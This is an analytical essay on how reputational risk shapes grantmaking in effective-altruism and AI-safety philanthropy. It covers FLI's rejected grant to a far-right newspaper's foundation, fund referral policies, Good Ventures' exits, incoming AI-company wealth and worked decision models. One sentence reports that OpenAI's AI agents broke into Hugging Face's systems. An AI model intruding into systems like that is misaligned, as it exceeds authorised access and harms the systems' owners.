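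FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, had signed a letter saying that FLI had approved the grant and intended to pay it promptly once the foundation had registered. Andersson told the county authority about the money because an official there doubted that the foundation could survive on its starting funds of about $9,500. The official replied that the county could not count money that nobody had yet granted. The letter was now a public record, and Expo obtained it through a records request.

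When Expo contacted Tegmark in mid-December, he answered that FLI had "not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia". Expo then showed him the letter, and he stopped replying. FLI later explained that his mother had died on the day Expo first wrote. A law firm took over the correspondence, and Expo published its report on 13 January 2023.

Press coverage immediately extended to FLI's donors. Expo named Elon Musk in its headline, and VICE World News opened its report with the millions Musk had given FLI. VICE also mentioned Vitalik Buterin, who had donated $25 million in 2021. Tegmark objected that Musk had no role in FLI's grant decisions and that none of Musk's money would have gone to the newspaper.

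FLI's first public response did not help. In it, FLI complained about Expo's headline, pointed out that the Swedish state had given the newspaper about $30,000 in 2021, and said it made "no apologies" for engaging with people across the political spectrum. Sweden's press subsidies are meant to be politically neutral, so the payment was poor evidence that the newspaper was respectable.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave a fuller explanation on 18 January in its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023), which lists seven steps in its grantmaking. In the first four, FLI receives a proposal, vets it, decides that it intends to pay and tells the applicant. It looks more deeply into who the applicant is only at step five, then sends a binding agreement at step six and pays at step seven. The Swedish foundation passed step four in August and failed at step five in November,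 a month before Expo's first email.

FLI said its first check had missed so much because the newspaper played down its extremism and because people now use labels such as "far right" so loosely that staff had learned to doubt them. Staff had classed Nya Dagbladet as right of centre and critical of the establishment, and noticed that it was one of the few Swedish newspapers to oppose stationing nuclear weapons in the country. When they looked more closely, they found that it endorsed "ethnopluralism", the doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart in their own territories.

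Funders who sensibly distrust labels can judge a newspaper by reading it, and Nya Dagbladet's editors had published the articles Expo quoted. FLI also had an unusually easy way to find out more, because Tegmark is Swedish and his brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had written for the newspaper for several years. FLI replied that the newspaper never paid Shapiro and that the proposal requested no money for him. That answers the charge that he stood to profit, but not whether the family connection made FLI readier to trust the applicant. Shapiro declined to tell Expo whether he had been involved in contacts between FLI and the applicant.

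Some forum users accused FLI of lying, either in the letter, where Tegmark named registration as the only remaining condition, or later, when it described a further round of checks. The dates partly support FLI, which still did not pay after the county registered the foundation on 20 October. But the letter was misleading even if nobody meant it to be. Applicants ask for such letters to show them to other people, and a sentence about the remaining checks would have warned those people that FLI might still refuse.

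FLI will now examine an applicant organisation, its staff and its history before going further, unless the applicant is already well known to it or "clearly unexceptionable", such as a major university. It also promised more internal review and, in some cases, review by outsiders. The extra scrutiny falls mostly on new and obscure applicants, though a few hours of reading is a small burden compared with exclusion.

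FLI says it refused the grant because the newspaper's views contradicted the institute's values, which would have been a good reason even if nobody had ever found out about the offer. The reputational risk came mainly from the offer itself. A funder takes on association risk as soon as it makes a written promise, so it needs to know whom it is dealing with by then.

Better vetting only reveals what an applicant has already done. In a discussion started by Ozzie Gooen, a researcher who often writes about the movement's institutions, Moskovitz complained that he had little control over people linked to him. He could withhold money only after the fact, and doing so would greatly damage his reputation within the community. He could not have stopped Bankman-Fried from going on podcasts, or stopped the one or two effective altruists who, he believed, had joined Musk's government cost-cutting team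 and helped to dismantle American foreign aid.

### Passing a grant to someone else

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pooled donations and mostly made small grants. By December 2021, EA Funds, which ran the fund, let grantees opt out of public reports. It also had a formal option for private grants that its staff were uncomfortable making with donors' money. They might ask to forward the application to private donors or other large funders.

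EA Funds introduced this policy to protect applicants. Some people had not applied because a public report might hurt their job prospects or reveal that they needed help with their mental health. The fund could also use the policy for grants that would embarrass it. Staff confirmed that they typically referred private grants to private funders, but gave no examples.

Donors disliked the secrecy, especially after FTX collapsed. One called the fund a black box that might be paying its managers' friends, and warned that a mismanaged fund would damage the whole movement's reputation. Another said that "Don't you trust me?" is what a conman asks. Staff answered that very few grants went unreported and that trustees oversaw the large ones, and advised anyone who did not trust their judgement to give elsewhere. The policy therefore reduced one reputational risk but added another, since a scandal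 over a hidden grant would look much worse than one over a published grant.

Manifund, by contrast, made everything public when it began giving budgets to "regrantors", individuals who choose grants on its behalf, including who recommended each grant and why. In its guide to the programme, it advised people whose grants were unsuitable for publication to try LTFF, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) or Open Philanthropy.

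Manifold for Charity, the charity behind Manifund, checks that a grant is legal, benefits the public and fits its mission and values, according to its *Process for selecting grantees*. The document lists no test for reputation, although "values" could cover a case like Nya Dagbladet. Staff have described reading the proposal and briefly searching online for the recipient. They would quickly find a well-known scandal but might easily miss an editorial in Swedish.

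ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, also passed applications to another funder, but apparently not to protect its reputation. According to *Long Term Future Fund*, a wiki page that reproduces Alexander's explanation, LTFF volunteered to judge every application connected with AI, rationality or effective altruism. Alexander accepted because LTFF had more expertise and more money, and he did not mention embarrassment.

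These referrals work only if some funder eventually agrees to pay. Manifund referred people to LTFF and Open Philanthropy, and LTFF referred them to private donors and other large funds. After June 2024, Open Philanthropy could no longer use Good Ventures' money for the closed areas, and in August 2026 LTFF announced that it would shut down.

### Rules set by the people who run a fund

In 2019 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) only recommended grants. Their host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, then checked that each grant fitted the Centre's charitable aims and was practical to pay, according to *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019). The stated tests did not include reputation.

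Seven years later, reputation was among the reasons for closing the fund. Caleb Parikh, who led it, wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that many of the grants he was most excited about had created the most legal risk for the Centre. Some were legally complex because they funded individuals, companies, or work close to policy. Others posed reputational risks for the Centre and for effective altruism. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and Parikh found himself "shaping what I was willing to consider" around what the Centre could handle.

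Habryka had alleged something similar about Open Philanthropy's staff, but his evidence came mostly from outsiders, whereas Parikh was describing his own behaviour. Parikh did not say how many grants he had passed over or how many of them raised reputational rather than legal problems, and most of his examples involved legal problems. He also thought the Centre's caution was reasonable. EA Funds explained when the two organisations merged that the Centre wants its funds to be an example of effective altruism that it can recommend widely. A fund with that role has more to lose from an embarrassing grant than a private donor does.

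The managers did not become more cautious with the remaining money. They planned to spend up to three-quarters of it themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons, and to give the rest to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund will publish grants by default. It will leave private grants out of its database but count them in its published totals, much as a donor had suggested during the argument over LTFF's secrecy.

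SFF's rules are harder to establish, because the most detailed public account comes from a critic. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka said that SFF had recently adopted a lifetime funding ban for anyone who did anything that looked remotely like advocating violence. He said the ban even covered jokes in which a fictional character advocates violence. He thought no part of the rule was useful, and feared that people would use it to frighten or prosecute their opponents.

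Habryka also described a larger restriction. SFF lets selected people make "speculation grants" so that projects don't have to wait for the annual round. He said that in 2026 SFF blocked these grants for all advocacy organisations, after about 25 of them had been led to expect the money. He guessed that this delayed between $3 million and $10 million. The groups could still receive money in the main round.

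Habryka helped build SFF's process and was about to launch a competitor, so he had reason to dwell on its faults. He also didn't report why SFF blocked the grants, and the law on advocacy by charities may be the reason. SFF has still funded some strange things. Habryka mentions in his announcement of *Lightcone Commons* that Tallinn's giving has supported legal rights for rivers, longevity research, and pronatalist.org, which promotes the cause that two of Manifest's disputed guests are known for.

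SFF protects unusual projects mostly through its structure. Each recommender ranks the projects they would fund, and the donor decides how much money to put behind each recommender. A project that nine recommenders find embarrassing can still get money if the tenth ranks it highly and the donor trusts that person. A central rule, such as the one on violence, removes this protection because it applies before recommenders rank projects.

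### What was left for the excluded groups

As a recommender in SFF's 2024 round, Benjamin Todd read the applications and saw which good ones were short of funding. He guessed that many of the groups Good Ventures had stopped funding had access to only about 25% of philanthropic money for AI safety. He also estimated that these groups faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in that round than other groups did.

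Open Philanthropy usually assumes logarithmic returns to funding. Under that assumption, work that would receive $6 million if it faced the same bar as other work would receive $4 million, a third less, if its bar were 1.5 times as high, and $2 million, two thirds less, if its bar were three times as high.

Todd published no calculation for either number and marked the first as a guess. That guess doesn't fit easily with his other estimate, that Good Ventures supplied more than half of the money. If Good Ventures supplied only slightly more than half, the excluded groups should have been able to approach donors who held nearly all the rest. They could reach only a quarter of the money if Good Ventures supplied closer to 75%, or if many other donors were also unwilling to fund them or hard to approach.

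His list also mixes several kinds of exclusion. It includes rationality groups, right-leaning think tanks and outreach to high-school students, which Good Ventures had stopped funding. But it also includes political campaigns, which foundations cannot legally support, and groups that Open Philanthropy judged too weak. More than 20 think tanks outside the United States were on the list partly because they themselves avoided the funding, so as not to appear to be under American influence. The 25% and the higher bar apply to the whole list, so the effect of reputation alone must be smaller or at least less certain.

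SFF responded to the opportunities by giving more than $19 million, against an initial target of $5–15 million. Todd thought this still left funding gaps, and SFF published a list of groups that would have received more if it had given another $5 million or $10 million. Todd warned that recommenders had put less thought into that list. Exceeding the target is evidence that people with money at stake saw unusually good projects. It doesn't show that Good Ventures' exits created all of these opportunities, since Todd also wanted more money for groups such as SecureBio, which works on biological risks and was outside the areas Good Ventures had left. Recommenders also mostly see groups that need money, which may make the funding shortage look worse than it is.

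Todd expected new donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years. This has partly happened in some areas, as with the Navigation Fund's rescue of animal groups and Longview's programme on digital minds.

### Money from AI companies

Open Philanthropy presented its new name, Coefficient Giving, as part of its growing work with donors other than Good Ventures, and did not cite reputation as a reason for the change. If its leaders also hoped to leave old controversies behind, the attacks of 2026 suggest that critics soon connected the new name with the old organization.

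Much larger sums may be on the way from people who own shares in AI companies. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes this figure as a modelled projection that depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. EA Funds cited Nan Ransohoff's estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion when it launched the Transformative AI Fund, and argued that the field would soon be short of organisations, not money.

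Coefficient expects growing sums from Good Ventures and other funders and has already begun to spend more as a result, though not on reputationally risky grants. In 2026 it raised its support for GiveWell's recommended charities from the $175 million it had promised to $1 billion. It called this a one-off surge and attributed it mainly to the expected growth in funding.

The new money from AI fortunes has its own association risk. Coefficient funds Redwood Research, one of two groups OpenAI brought in to investigate after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Stan pointed out that if AI fortunes pay for such groups, independent scrutiny of AI companies will depend on those companies' share prices. A group that investigates them may then gain a large budget but lose some of the public's trust, even if its staff are honest.

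Grantees have raised similar worries about donors they cannot identify. When Manifund offered $200,000 for projects chosen by the community, a commenter on *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice* noted that the donor was anonymous. Recipients would have to trust Manifund to have checked the donor as carefully as they would have themselves, which was a reasonable concern after FTX.

### Caution among the new donors

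Nobody has published figures on whether the new donors avoid controversial grantees more than Good Ventures does. Most people who expect them to be cautious are building an alternative. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer and four-time SFF recommender, predicted in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that new donors would by default make "legible, safe choices" or give to bureaucratic funds, and would miss small and weird projects. He was about to become a paid evaluator for Lightcone Commons, though he remained positive about SFF.

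Habryka blamed the advisers more than the donors. He told Chen that Longview has to select grants that look credible at first glance, and that this "often gets rid of 99% of the impact". He expected many Anthropic employees to feel burned within a year or two, when they realised that advisers had kept grants from them for fear that they would find the grants weird or that another funder would be angry. He had described the same problem at Open Philanthropy, but advisers with many donors have many more people they might offend.

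The 99% figure is rhetorical, and Longview's record does not fit the claim well. Longview helped to launch the first large call for work on digital minds, which Good Ventures had considered too awkward to fund. An adviser that cared only about looking safe would probably not have done that. Longview may still hold back other kinds of grant for reputational reasons, and Habryka was in a better position than most to hear of them.

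AI companies have been careful about their association with effective altruism. Gooen noted that Anthropic had kept about as much distance from the movement as it could "semi-honestly" manage, and thought this was probably safer for both sides than Bankman-Fried's constant promotion of it. One commenter accepted the distance but objected to the implied denial of past involvement, which they said made effective altruism look like "something toxic you want to dodge". Gooen had also heard several reports of people being refused jobs in AI policy because of their history in the movement. Employees of AI companies need not follow their employer's line when they donate their own money, but some will presumably share its wariness.

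Lightcone Commons gives some evidence in the other direction. Everyone who joins risks being linked to other funders' grants, yet the sums on its tentative first list totaled roughly $24 million. Tallinn offered $10 million of this on condition that others matched it. Two anonymous donors offered at least $5 million between them, about a fifth of the total. Donors face little personal risk from backing an embarrassing project while they stay anonymous, so these two may be willing to fund such projects but still worry about being publicly linked to them.

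Smaller donors have fewer funds to give to. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Longview closed its Emerging Challenges Fund in the same year that LTFF closed. Both had let ordinary people pool their money. The Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million, partly replaces them. It is open to work on digital minds, though it expects this to be a small minority of its grants.

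New donors also have to work out why a project is short of money. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, written by someone who worked for LTFF, warns that other funders sometimes have a good reason for passing on a well-known project. But if Good Ventures drops a group over its public image and doesn't explain why, a new donor who would not mind that image might suspect fraud or poor results and decline too. Lightcone Commons partly addresses this by showing funders the applications and almost all of the evaluations before they commit money, although each evaluator can still decide who sees their reasoning.

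## Should a funder's reputation decide what gets funded?

Donors who are new to the field will have to decide how much an embarrassing grant should worry them. A simple rule sets out what goes into that decision. A funder should make a grant if

V − p × (F + O) ≥ b × G

where V is the value of the work, p is the chance of a scandal, F is what a scandal would cost the funder, O is what it would cost everyone else, b is the funding bar and G is the size of the grant. F and O include lost time and influence as well as lost money, all converted into the same units as V.

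Suppose a research group asks for $1 million to do work worth $2.6 million. (All numbers here are illustrative.) The funder requires at least $2 of value per dollar granted, so at least $2 million of value must remain after it subtracts the expected cost of a scandal. A scandal has a 5% chance of happening and would cost the funder $6 million and everyone else $8 million.

| Who decides | Expected cost of a scandal | Value left | Decision | Highest acceptable chance of a scandal |
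|---|---|---|---|---|
| A funder that counts everyone's costs | $700,000 | $1.9 million | Decline | 4.3% |
| The same funder, ignoring harm to others | $300,000 | $2.3 million | Fund | 10% |
| A second donor with only $1 million to lose, counting everyone's costs | $450,000 | $2.15 million | Fund | 6.7% |

The second donor can reasonably make a grant that the original funder should refuse, even though a scandal would still cost everyone else $8 million. But this is true only if the two donors have similar funding bars. If the second donor's bar were 2.2, it would decline too, and Todd guessed that the groups Good Ventures had dropped faced a bar at least 1.5 times as high as other groups did.

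The funder that counts everyone's losses should approve the grant if the chance of a scandal is 4% and reject it if the chance is 5%, but nobody can predict a small research group's conduct that precisely.

Now suppose an adviser recommends grants to a donor. The donor counts only his own costs, so he would accept this grant, which clears his bar by $300,000. The adviser doesn't know that and thinks there is a 70% chance he will refuse. A refusal would waste her work and some of his trust in her, which together are worth $200,000. Proposing the grant has an expected gain of $90,000 and an expected loss of $140,000, so she drops it. Habryka thinks this is how Open Philanthropy came to favour projects that looked obviously safe. If a short conversation with the donor lowered her estimate of the chance of refusal to 50%, she would propose the grant.

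The rule also leaves out the damage that refusing a grant can do to a funder's reputation. Moskovitz has complained that withholding money hurts his standing among effective altruists, and a funder that cares about its reputation should count that too.

### Why a funder might count its reputation

One argument is that the field's good name is a shared resource, like a fishery. Outsiders judge each organisation partly by the others, and their opinions affect whether legislators will meet it and whether talented people will join it. An organisation that damages the shared reputation bears only a small part of the loss, so it will take more risks than the others would like. If this is right, someone should look after the common interest, and a funder that supports most of the organisations is well placed to do it.

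There is good evidence that outsiders judge by association. Berger came to regret the purchase of Wytham Abbey because it hurt people who had nothing to do with it. The same now happens to companies. Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the Trump White House had sharply criticised effective altruism and emphasised its least conventional interests, including animal welfare. Critics were using these interests against Anthropic, whose founders have close ties to the movement.

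But a reputation isn't much like a stock of fish, because different people want different things from it. Habryka told Moskovitz that people value intellectual integrity and a willingness to stand up for one's values. An organisation that drops an awkward project may gain standing with congressional staff and lose it with the researchers it hopes to hire. The fishery argument does show that funders should consider harm to others, but not that dropping unusual work reduces that harm.

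Another argument is that someone who knowingly pays for a project shares responsibility for it, and nobody has a duty to support any particular project, however good. A donor may therefore refuse a grant even if it would do more good than harm. One commenter on the 2024 announcement was less worried after reading Moskovitz's explanations, because it seemed healthy for people to fund what they wholeheartedly believe in. The commenter thought that disliking the headaches that come with funding something was a legitimate reason for a donor to be less than wholehearted about it.

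If this argument succeeds, it gives a donor a reason to refuse work that he objects to himself, but not work that only other people object to. A donor who would happily pay for a project in secret is worried about his reputation, and he can't defend that worry by appealing to his conscience.

Habryka's reply, that donors are also responsible for what they withhold, is most convincing when the donor helped create the need. A donor who encouraged 20 people to leave other careers and work in a small field owes them more when he stops funding it than a stranger who never gave anything does. He may still stop, but he should take some care over how he does it.

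The third argument, which Moskovitz made most often, is that attention and political influence are scarcer than money, and controversial grants use up more of both than other grants do. If a donor spends half of a meeting with a senator explaining why he funds research on insects, he has only the other half to discuss AI. He should therefore count the lost time against the insect grant.

Habryka thought donors don't have to defend everything they fund. Another commenter asked why Good Ventures, which had successfully handed most of its grantmaking to Open Philanthropy, could not hand over this burden too. The commenter suggested that things might have gone better if Open Philanthropy had tried harder to act as the couple's agent and relied less on its own opinion of what was good. Staff could have taken over much of the explaining but not the blame, because critics prefer to attack the person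 with the money.

The scarcity argument is sound, but it applies to everything a donor is known for. In November 2026, Moskovitz was answering questions about his investment in Anthropic, not about a grant. He had been one of the company's earliest investors, and it was about to sell shares to the public. According to a New York Times article that Matrice Jacobine (2026) shared in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, he said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that AI was moving too fast. They had moved the shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 to avoid profiting personally. If a donor wants to save his influence for AI safety, an investment like this probably matters far more than a few shrimp welfare grants.

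### Why it might do better to ignore it

Funders are bad at predicting scandals. Open Philanthropy saw no major risk to itself in Wytham Abbey, and the Future of Life Institute sent a far-right newspaper's foundation a letter promising money. Some attacks would be almost impossible to foresee. In 2010 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote a guest post for GiveWell explaining his donations for the previous year, in which he judged an adult's death to be perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. Olson describes how Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, publicised the post sixteen years later. If funders can't tell which grants will cause trouble, they will refuse good work and still have scandals.

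A screen doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful, though. Imagine 100 grants like the one in the table, except that only three of them will cause a scandal. At 3%, the average grant is worth making. Suppose staff refuse the 20 that worry them most. Each refusal loses $600,000 of value above the bar, or $12 million in total, and each scandal they avoid saves $14 million. If they choose no better than chance, they will avoid 0.6 scandals on average, which saves $8.4 million, less than the refusals lose. If they catch one of the three, the net gain is $2 million.

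So the objection rules out screening for reputational risk only if the screening is no better than guessing, not if it is merely poor. Nobody has published a record of how often grantmakers' worries came true, so it is hard to say whether funders do better than guessing. A funder could find out with little effort by writing down an estimate of the risk for each grant and comparing it with what happened a few years later.

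Another objection is that giving in to pressure invites more of it. When a funder drops a grantee after bad publicity, people learn that attacks work and are more likely to attack again. Habryka warned Moskovitz that he had shown he was vulnerable to reputational threats, and that this would make his life more unpleasant overall.

This is a serious problem for a funder that retreats each time someone complains. It applies less to the 2024 exits, because no journalist had been demanding that Good Ventures stop funding shrimp welfare, and none could claim a victory when it did. Many of the later attacks on effective altruism were also part of political fights over AI, and critics would probably have made them whatever the foundation funded. Critics have little to gain from attacking a funder that sets its policy in advance and also applies it to areas that draw no criticism.

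Grantees and their friends also put pressure on funders. Moskovitz felt that effective altruists fought over every concession he made. If giving in to hostile journalists encourages them, giving in to disappointed grantees presumably encourages the grantees too.

The most worrying objection is that researchers who depend on one funder try to work out what it dislikes. Some will avoid those subjects, and others will soften a conclusion or leave it out. When the funder then finds that their work supports its existing priorities, nobody, including the funder, can tell how much of the agreement is real.

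The funder's advisers can go wrong in the same way. Habryka expected Open Philanthropy's cost-effectiveness estimates to be least accurate on subjects where Good Ventures had strong opinions related to reputation. He gave no example of a distorted estimate, but an adviser has a clear incentive to come to agree with its main client on such subjects, because repeated disagreement makes the relationship difficult.

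Mistakes can also spread to other donors. One commenter knew several people who treated Open Philanthropy's budget split as a considered judgement about which causes were best, and assumed they would reach the same conclusion. If part of that split reflects what a particular couple finds awkward, people who copy it are partly copying the couple's discomfort. The commenter suggested a standing notice, which would take almost no effort, saying that many of the organisation's priorities depend on the private opinions of its donors and leaders, and that others should not expect to share them.

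A defender of the criterion can reply that every funder teaches researchers something about what it will pay for. A foundation that supports only cancer research doesn't corrupt science by neglecting arthritis. This reply works when a funder declines a whole subject, such as insect welfare, and doesn't mind what anyone concludes about it. It fails when the funder would support a subject as long as researchers reached answers it was comfortable with, or when working on an excluded subject puts a group's other grants at risk. The reported policy of refusing all of a group's work because of one project comes uncomfortably close to this, as does some think tanks' reason for keeping their distance from Republicans.

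### One donor or many

The arthritis comparison also depends on there being other foundations. If a donor who supplies 2% of a field's money dislikes a project, its staff lose one of many possible supporters. The same dislike can end the project if the donor supplies most of the money, even though he has the same right to spend it as he likes.

Suppose each donor has a 50% chance of refusing a good but embarrassing project to protect their reputation. With one donor, the project has a 50% chance of going unfunded. With five donors who decide independently and can each afford it, that chance falls to about 3%.

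The same arithmetic works against the field when a project is harmful. Suppose each donor has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. With five donors, the chance that at least one funds it is 41%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When many well-meaning people can each act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. The EA Forum's entry on the subject credits a 2016 paper by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. One participant in a forum discussion, *Issues with centralised grantmaking*, applied the idea to funding and added that the risk probably varies a lot by cause and type of project.

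A commenter told Moskovitz that one of the big downsides of having a second large donor, FTX, was how quickly money had flowed into things that looked bad and, in the commenter's opinion, were bad. The commenter said this had hurt the reputation of Open Philanthropy, which had no say in the funding. The commenter wanted both more donors and better public relations but didn't expect the movement to get both.

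Some forum users have doubted that the unilateralist's curse applies to grants at all. Donors can give a little or a lot, so one enthusiast with a modest budget can't always make a project happen. This limits the risk from expensive projects but doesn't protect reputations much, since even a very small grant can cause embarrassment.

In an older debate about the movement's funds, one user proposed putting several people with different worldviews in charge of each fund and letting each of them veto three grants a year. The limit would encourage them to save their vetoes for grants that might harm everyone, whereas a dominant funder can refuse as often as it likes. Another user pointed out that vetoes can stop bad grants but don't help good projects that nobody funds.

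The argument for having someone who can restrain grants therefore supports restraining only those that would seriously harm others. It gives a dominant funder no reason to refuse projects whose main drawback is that they are tiring to defend. A dominant funder is also not a very reliable restraint, because it loses that power as soon as another billionaire takes an interest.

Much more philanthropic money may now be on its way. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, to a public benefit fund, and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their own equity. Berger forecasts $40 billion a year in new American giving, which, according to Stan, he equates to the annual spending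 of four or five Gates Foundations. In the month of the listing, though, the New York Times still described Moskovitz as the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits.

New donors will reduce one couple's power over the field only to the extent that they decide independently what to fund. The Anthropic fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so its grants will reflect on a business that the White House has already attacked for effective altruism's odder interests. That gives the fund a strong reason to prefer uncontroversial grants. Anthropic's employees may be more adventurous. About half of them take part in its donation-matching programme, according to Olson, and a few thousand people with different tastes are less likely to agree on what is too embarrassing to fund.

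The new donors also share one large risk. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz, like the AI companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation, have much of their wealth tied to the value of AI. He asked how likely it was that the leading companies would lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter reported that Claude had answered 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher. In such a crash, most of the field's donors would have to cut back at the same time. A scandal at a leading AI company might also embarrass many of them at once. Five donors who fail together offer a project much less protection than the 3% in the example suggests.

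### Can a donor give the money away and the blame with it?

Moskovitz could, in principle, give a large sum to an independent, legally separate organisation and let it fund whatever he finds too awkward. A commenter proposed this in 2024, suggesting a single gift that the organisation could spend quickly or make last. Good Ventures could then tell critics that it had no control over the decisions.

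The areas that Good Ventures left made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. An endowment of about $550 million, equal to one year of the foundation's giving, would be enough to support them indefinitely at their old level if it paid out 5% of its value each year.

Moskovitz replied that he had once suggested the same thing, and that his team had "politely and quite correctly" told him he was naive to expect critics to blame anyone else. He cited the case of Chesa Boudin, who was elected San Francisco's district attorney in late 2019 and sent fewer people to jail. Voters recalled Boudin in June 2022 (Vera Institute of Justice, *Criminal legal system, racial justice, and progressive advocates statement on recall*, 2022). Moskovitz attributed the couple's unpopularity in the city to a single 2019 grant to a group that later backed Boudin. He called the grant their "only association" with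 him.

Moskovitz didn't name the group. It was probably Real Justice PAC, a political committee that helps elect reform-minded prosecutors. Open Philanthropy supported it in April 2019 and later recommended another $750,000, paid into an account that the committee could use only outside California. Despite this precaution, Tuna and Moskovitz were still linked to a California campaign. LittleSis' *Chesa Boudin*, a page in a database of links between powerful people, lists a Real Justice-sponsored committee that opposed Boudin's recall. It says the couple founded Real Justice, whereas Open Philanthropy's records list it as a grantee.

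The example is less clear-cut than Moskovitz made it sound. Open Philanthropy also recommended $50,000 for San Francisco Rising, a coalition of local groups, because its staff believed the work could help the city's "recently elected prosecutor" carry out reforms. Good Ventures dates that support to February 2020, when the prosecutor was Boudin, and lists further support for the coalition's work on criminal justice. Moskovitz may not have known about such small grants, but people who thought his money had helped Boudin in office were not entirely wrong.

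The sums were much smaller than what others gave. The MacArthur Foundation gave $5.2 million to support Boudin's effort to reduce the city's jail population, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *MacArthur, the San Francisco DA, and the Pitfalls of Funding Government Programs*. That is more than 100 times the February 2020 grant.

Moskovitz also made all of these grants directly to the groups, on the advice of people who worked for him. An endowment whose trustees he didn't choose would be quite different, and we can't tell from the Boudin case how the public would treat it.

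Criminal justice offers a closer test. In late 2021 Open Philanthropy turned its programme on the subject into a separate organisation, Just Impact, with $50 million to spend over three and a half years. Fox News still ran an article in 2026 attacking the funder, by then called Coefficient Giving, for supporting "radical projects", including groups that wanted to defund the police. One of its targets was a $24,000 grant that the defunct programme had made years earlier to the Free Migration Project. The article used the grant to connect the funder to the group's 2026 Instagram post calling for the abolition of the federal immigration enforcement agency.

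Yet Open Philanthropy had itself made the grants that Fox News listed. Fox News mentioned Just Impact and its $50 million, but didn't blame Coefficient for anything Just Impact had funded since. This is only one article, and perhaps nobody had looked into Just Impact's later grants. But it suggests that a separation can protect a donor from blame for new grants, though not for old ones, so Moskovitz's advisers may have been too pessimistic.

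Habryka agreed with Moskovitz that an endowment would leave Moskovitz's reputation exposed. He also disliked adding layers between a donor and his grants to hide a connection, because he thought this destroys trust. He favoured an endowment because it would put decisions in the hands of people who do not answer to Good Ventures. This seems the better argument, since an endowment would reduce a donor's power over a field but might not protect him from blame. Moskovitz said he might return to the idea in some years if other donors never came. Habryka, who had advocated it for years, thought it was too late.

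### A separate home for new donors

Habryka also proposed that if Open Philanthropy found another very large donor, with more than about $200 million, some of its staff should leave and set up a new organisation for that donor. The donor could then be confident that the advice did not also serve to protect Moskovitz.

Moskovitz doubted that separation would protect him, since people had linked him even to FTX. He preferred to make Open Philanthropy less dependent on him, and was willing to leave its board or enlarge it so that his vote counted for less. He thought his power came from the lack of other donors rather than from formal control, and said he did not interfere with the donors it already had.

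Another commenter thought Habryka was too pessimistic about the long run. Many think tanks have started with a single funder and gradually gained others, as well as their own reputation. Coefficient Giving has followed this path, though Moskovitz and Tuna are still its main funders. Outsiders have been slow to notice the change, and Fox News still introduced it in 2026 as an organisation that the two mainly fund.

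Expanding Coefficient and creating a new organisation would solve different problems. A larger and more varied Coefficient would spread the blame and the work of explaining grants among more people, but its clients would all still rely on the same cautious adviser. A new organisation would have to find its own staff and repeat some of the same investigations, but projects that Coefficient's staff considered too awkward to mention could apply there. For a project with no other funder to approach, the second opinion is worth the duplicated work.

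### Lists, notice and exit grants

Good Ventures could reduce much of the harm from its exclusions, without changing any of them, by publishing a list of the subjects it won't fund. Other donors could then see where money was short, and researchers would not have to guess what it excludes. The list would not have to give reasons or name any organisations. A line such as "no work on wild animals, but we will fund other projects by groups that do it" would have answered most of the practical questions people asked in 2024.

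Moskovitz objected that every detail gives people something else to argue about. He was probably right about the first few weeks, but vagueness didn't prevent the arguments either, and it let outsiders supply their own explanations. Pollock, in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, called the foundation's announcement "classic PR speak" with almost no substance, and guessed that the real cause was the collapse of FTX. A published list would also make it harder for an adviser to be more cautious than the donor, since staff could check what the donor had ruled out. Its main disadvantage is that some grantees would rather nobody knew they had lost a funder.

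Longer notice and exit grants help donors meet their obligations to people who relied on them. Just Impact is an example of how generous an exit can be. Open Philanthropy had given about $130 million for criminal justice reform over six years, or a little under $22 million a year, and Just Impact's first $50 million came to about $14 million a year. The staff therefore had roughly two-thirds of the old budget for three and a half years, in their own organisation. Lightcone received a much smaller exit grant of $370,000 for its work outside LessWrong.

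Time helps a grantee only if it can use that time to find money. One commenter said that most nonprofits in the field receive just enough to cover their projects, whereas growing companies often spend 20–60% of their budgets on sales and marketing. The commenter thought Open Philanthropy might reasonably spend 20–40% of its money on finding new donors, directly or through its grantees. That seems very high for a whole budget but is a sensible share of an exit grant. A group given $500,000 and two years to replace its largest funder could spend $100,000 to $200,000 on a skilled fundraiser.

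A long exit keeps the donor linked to the grantee for longer. That hardly matters if he has lost interest in insects, but if he is leaving because he can't stand what the grantee does, he will want to go quickly. A single payment would let him do so and still give the group time to find other support.
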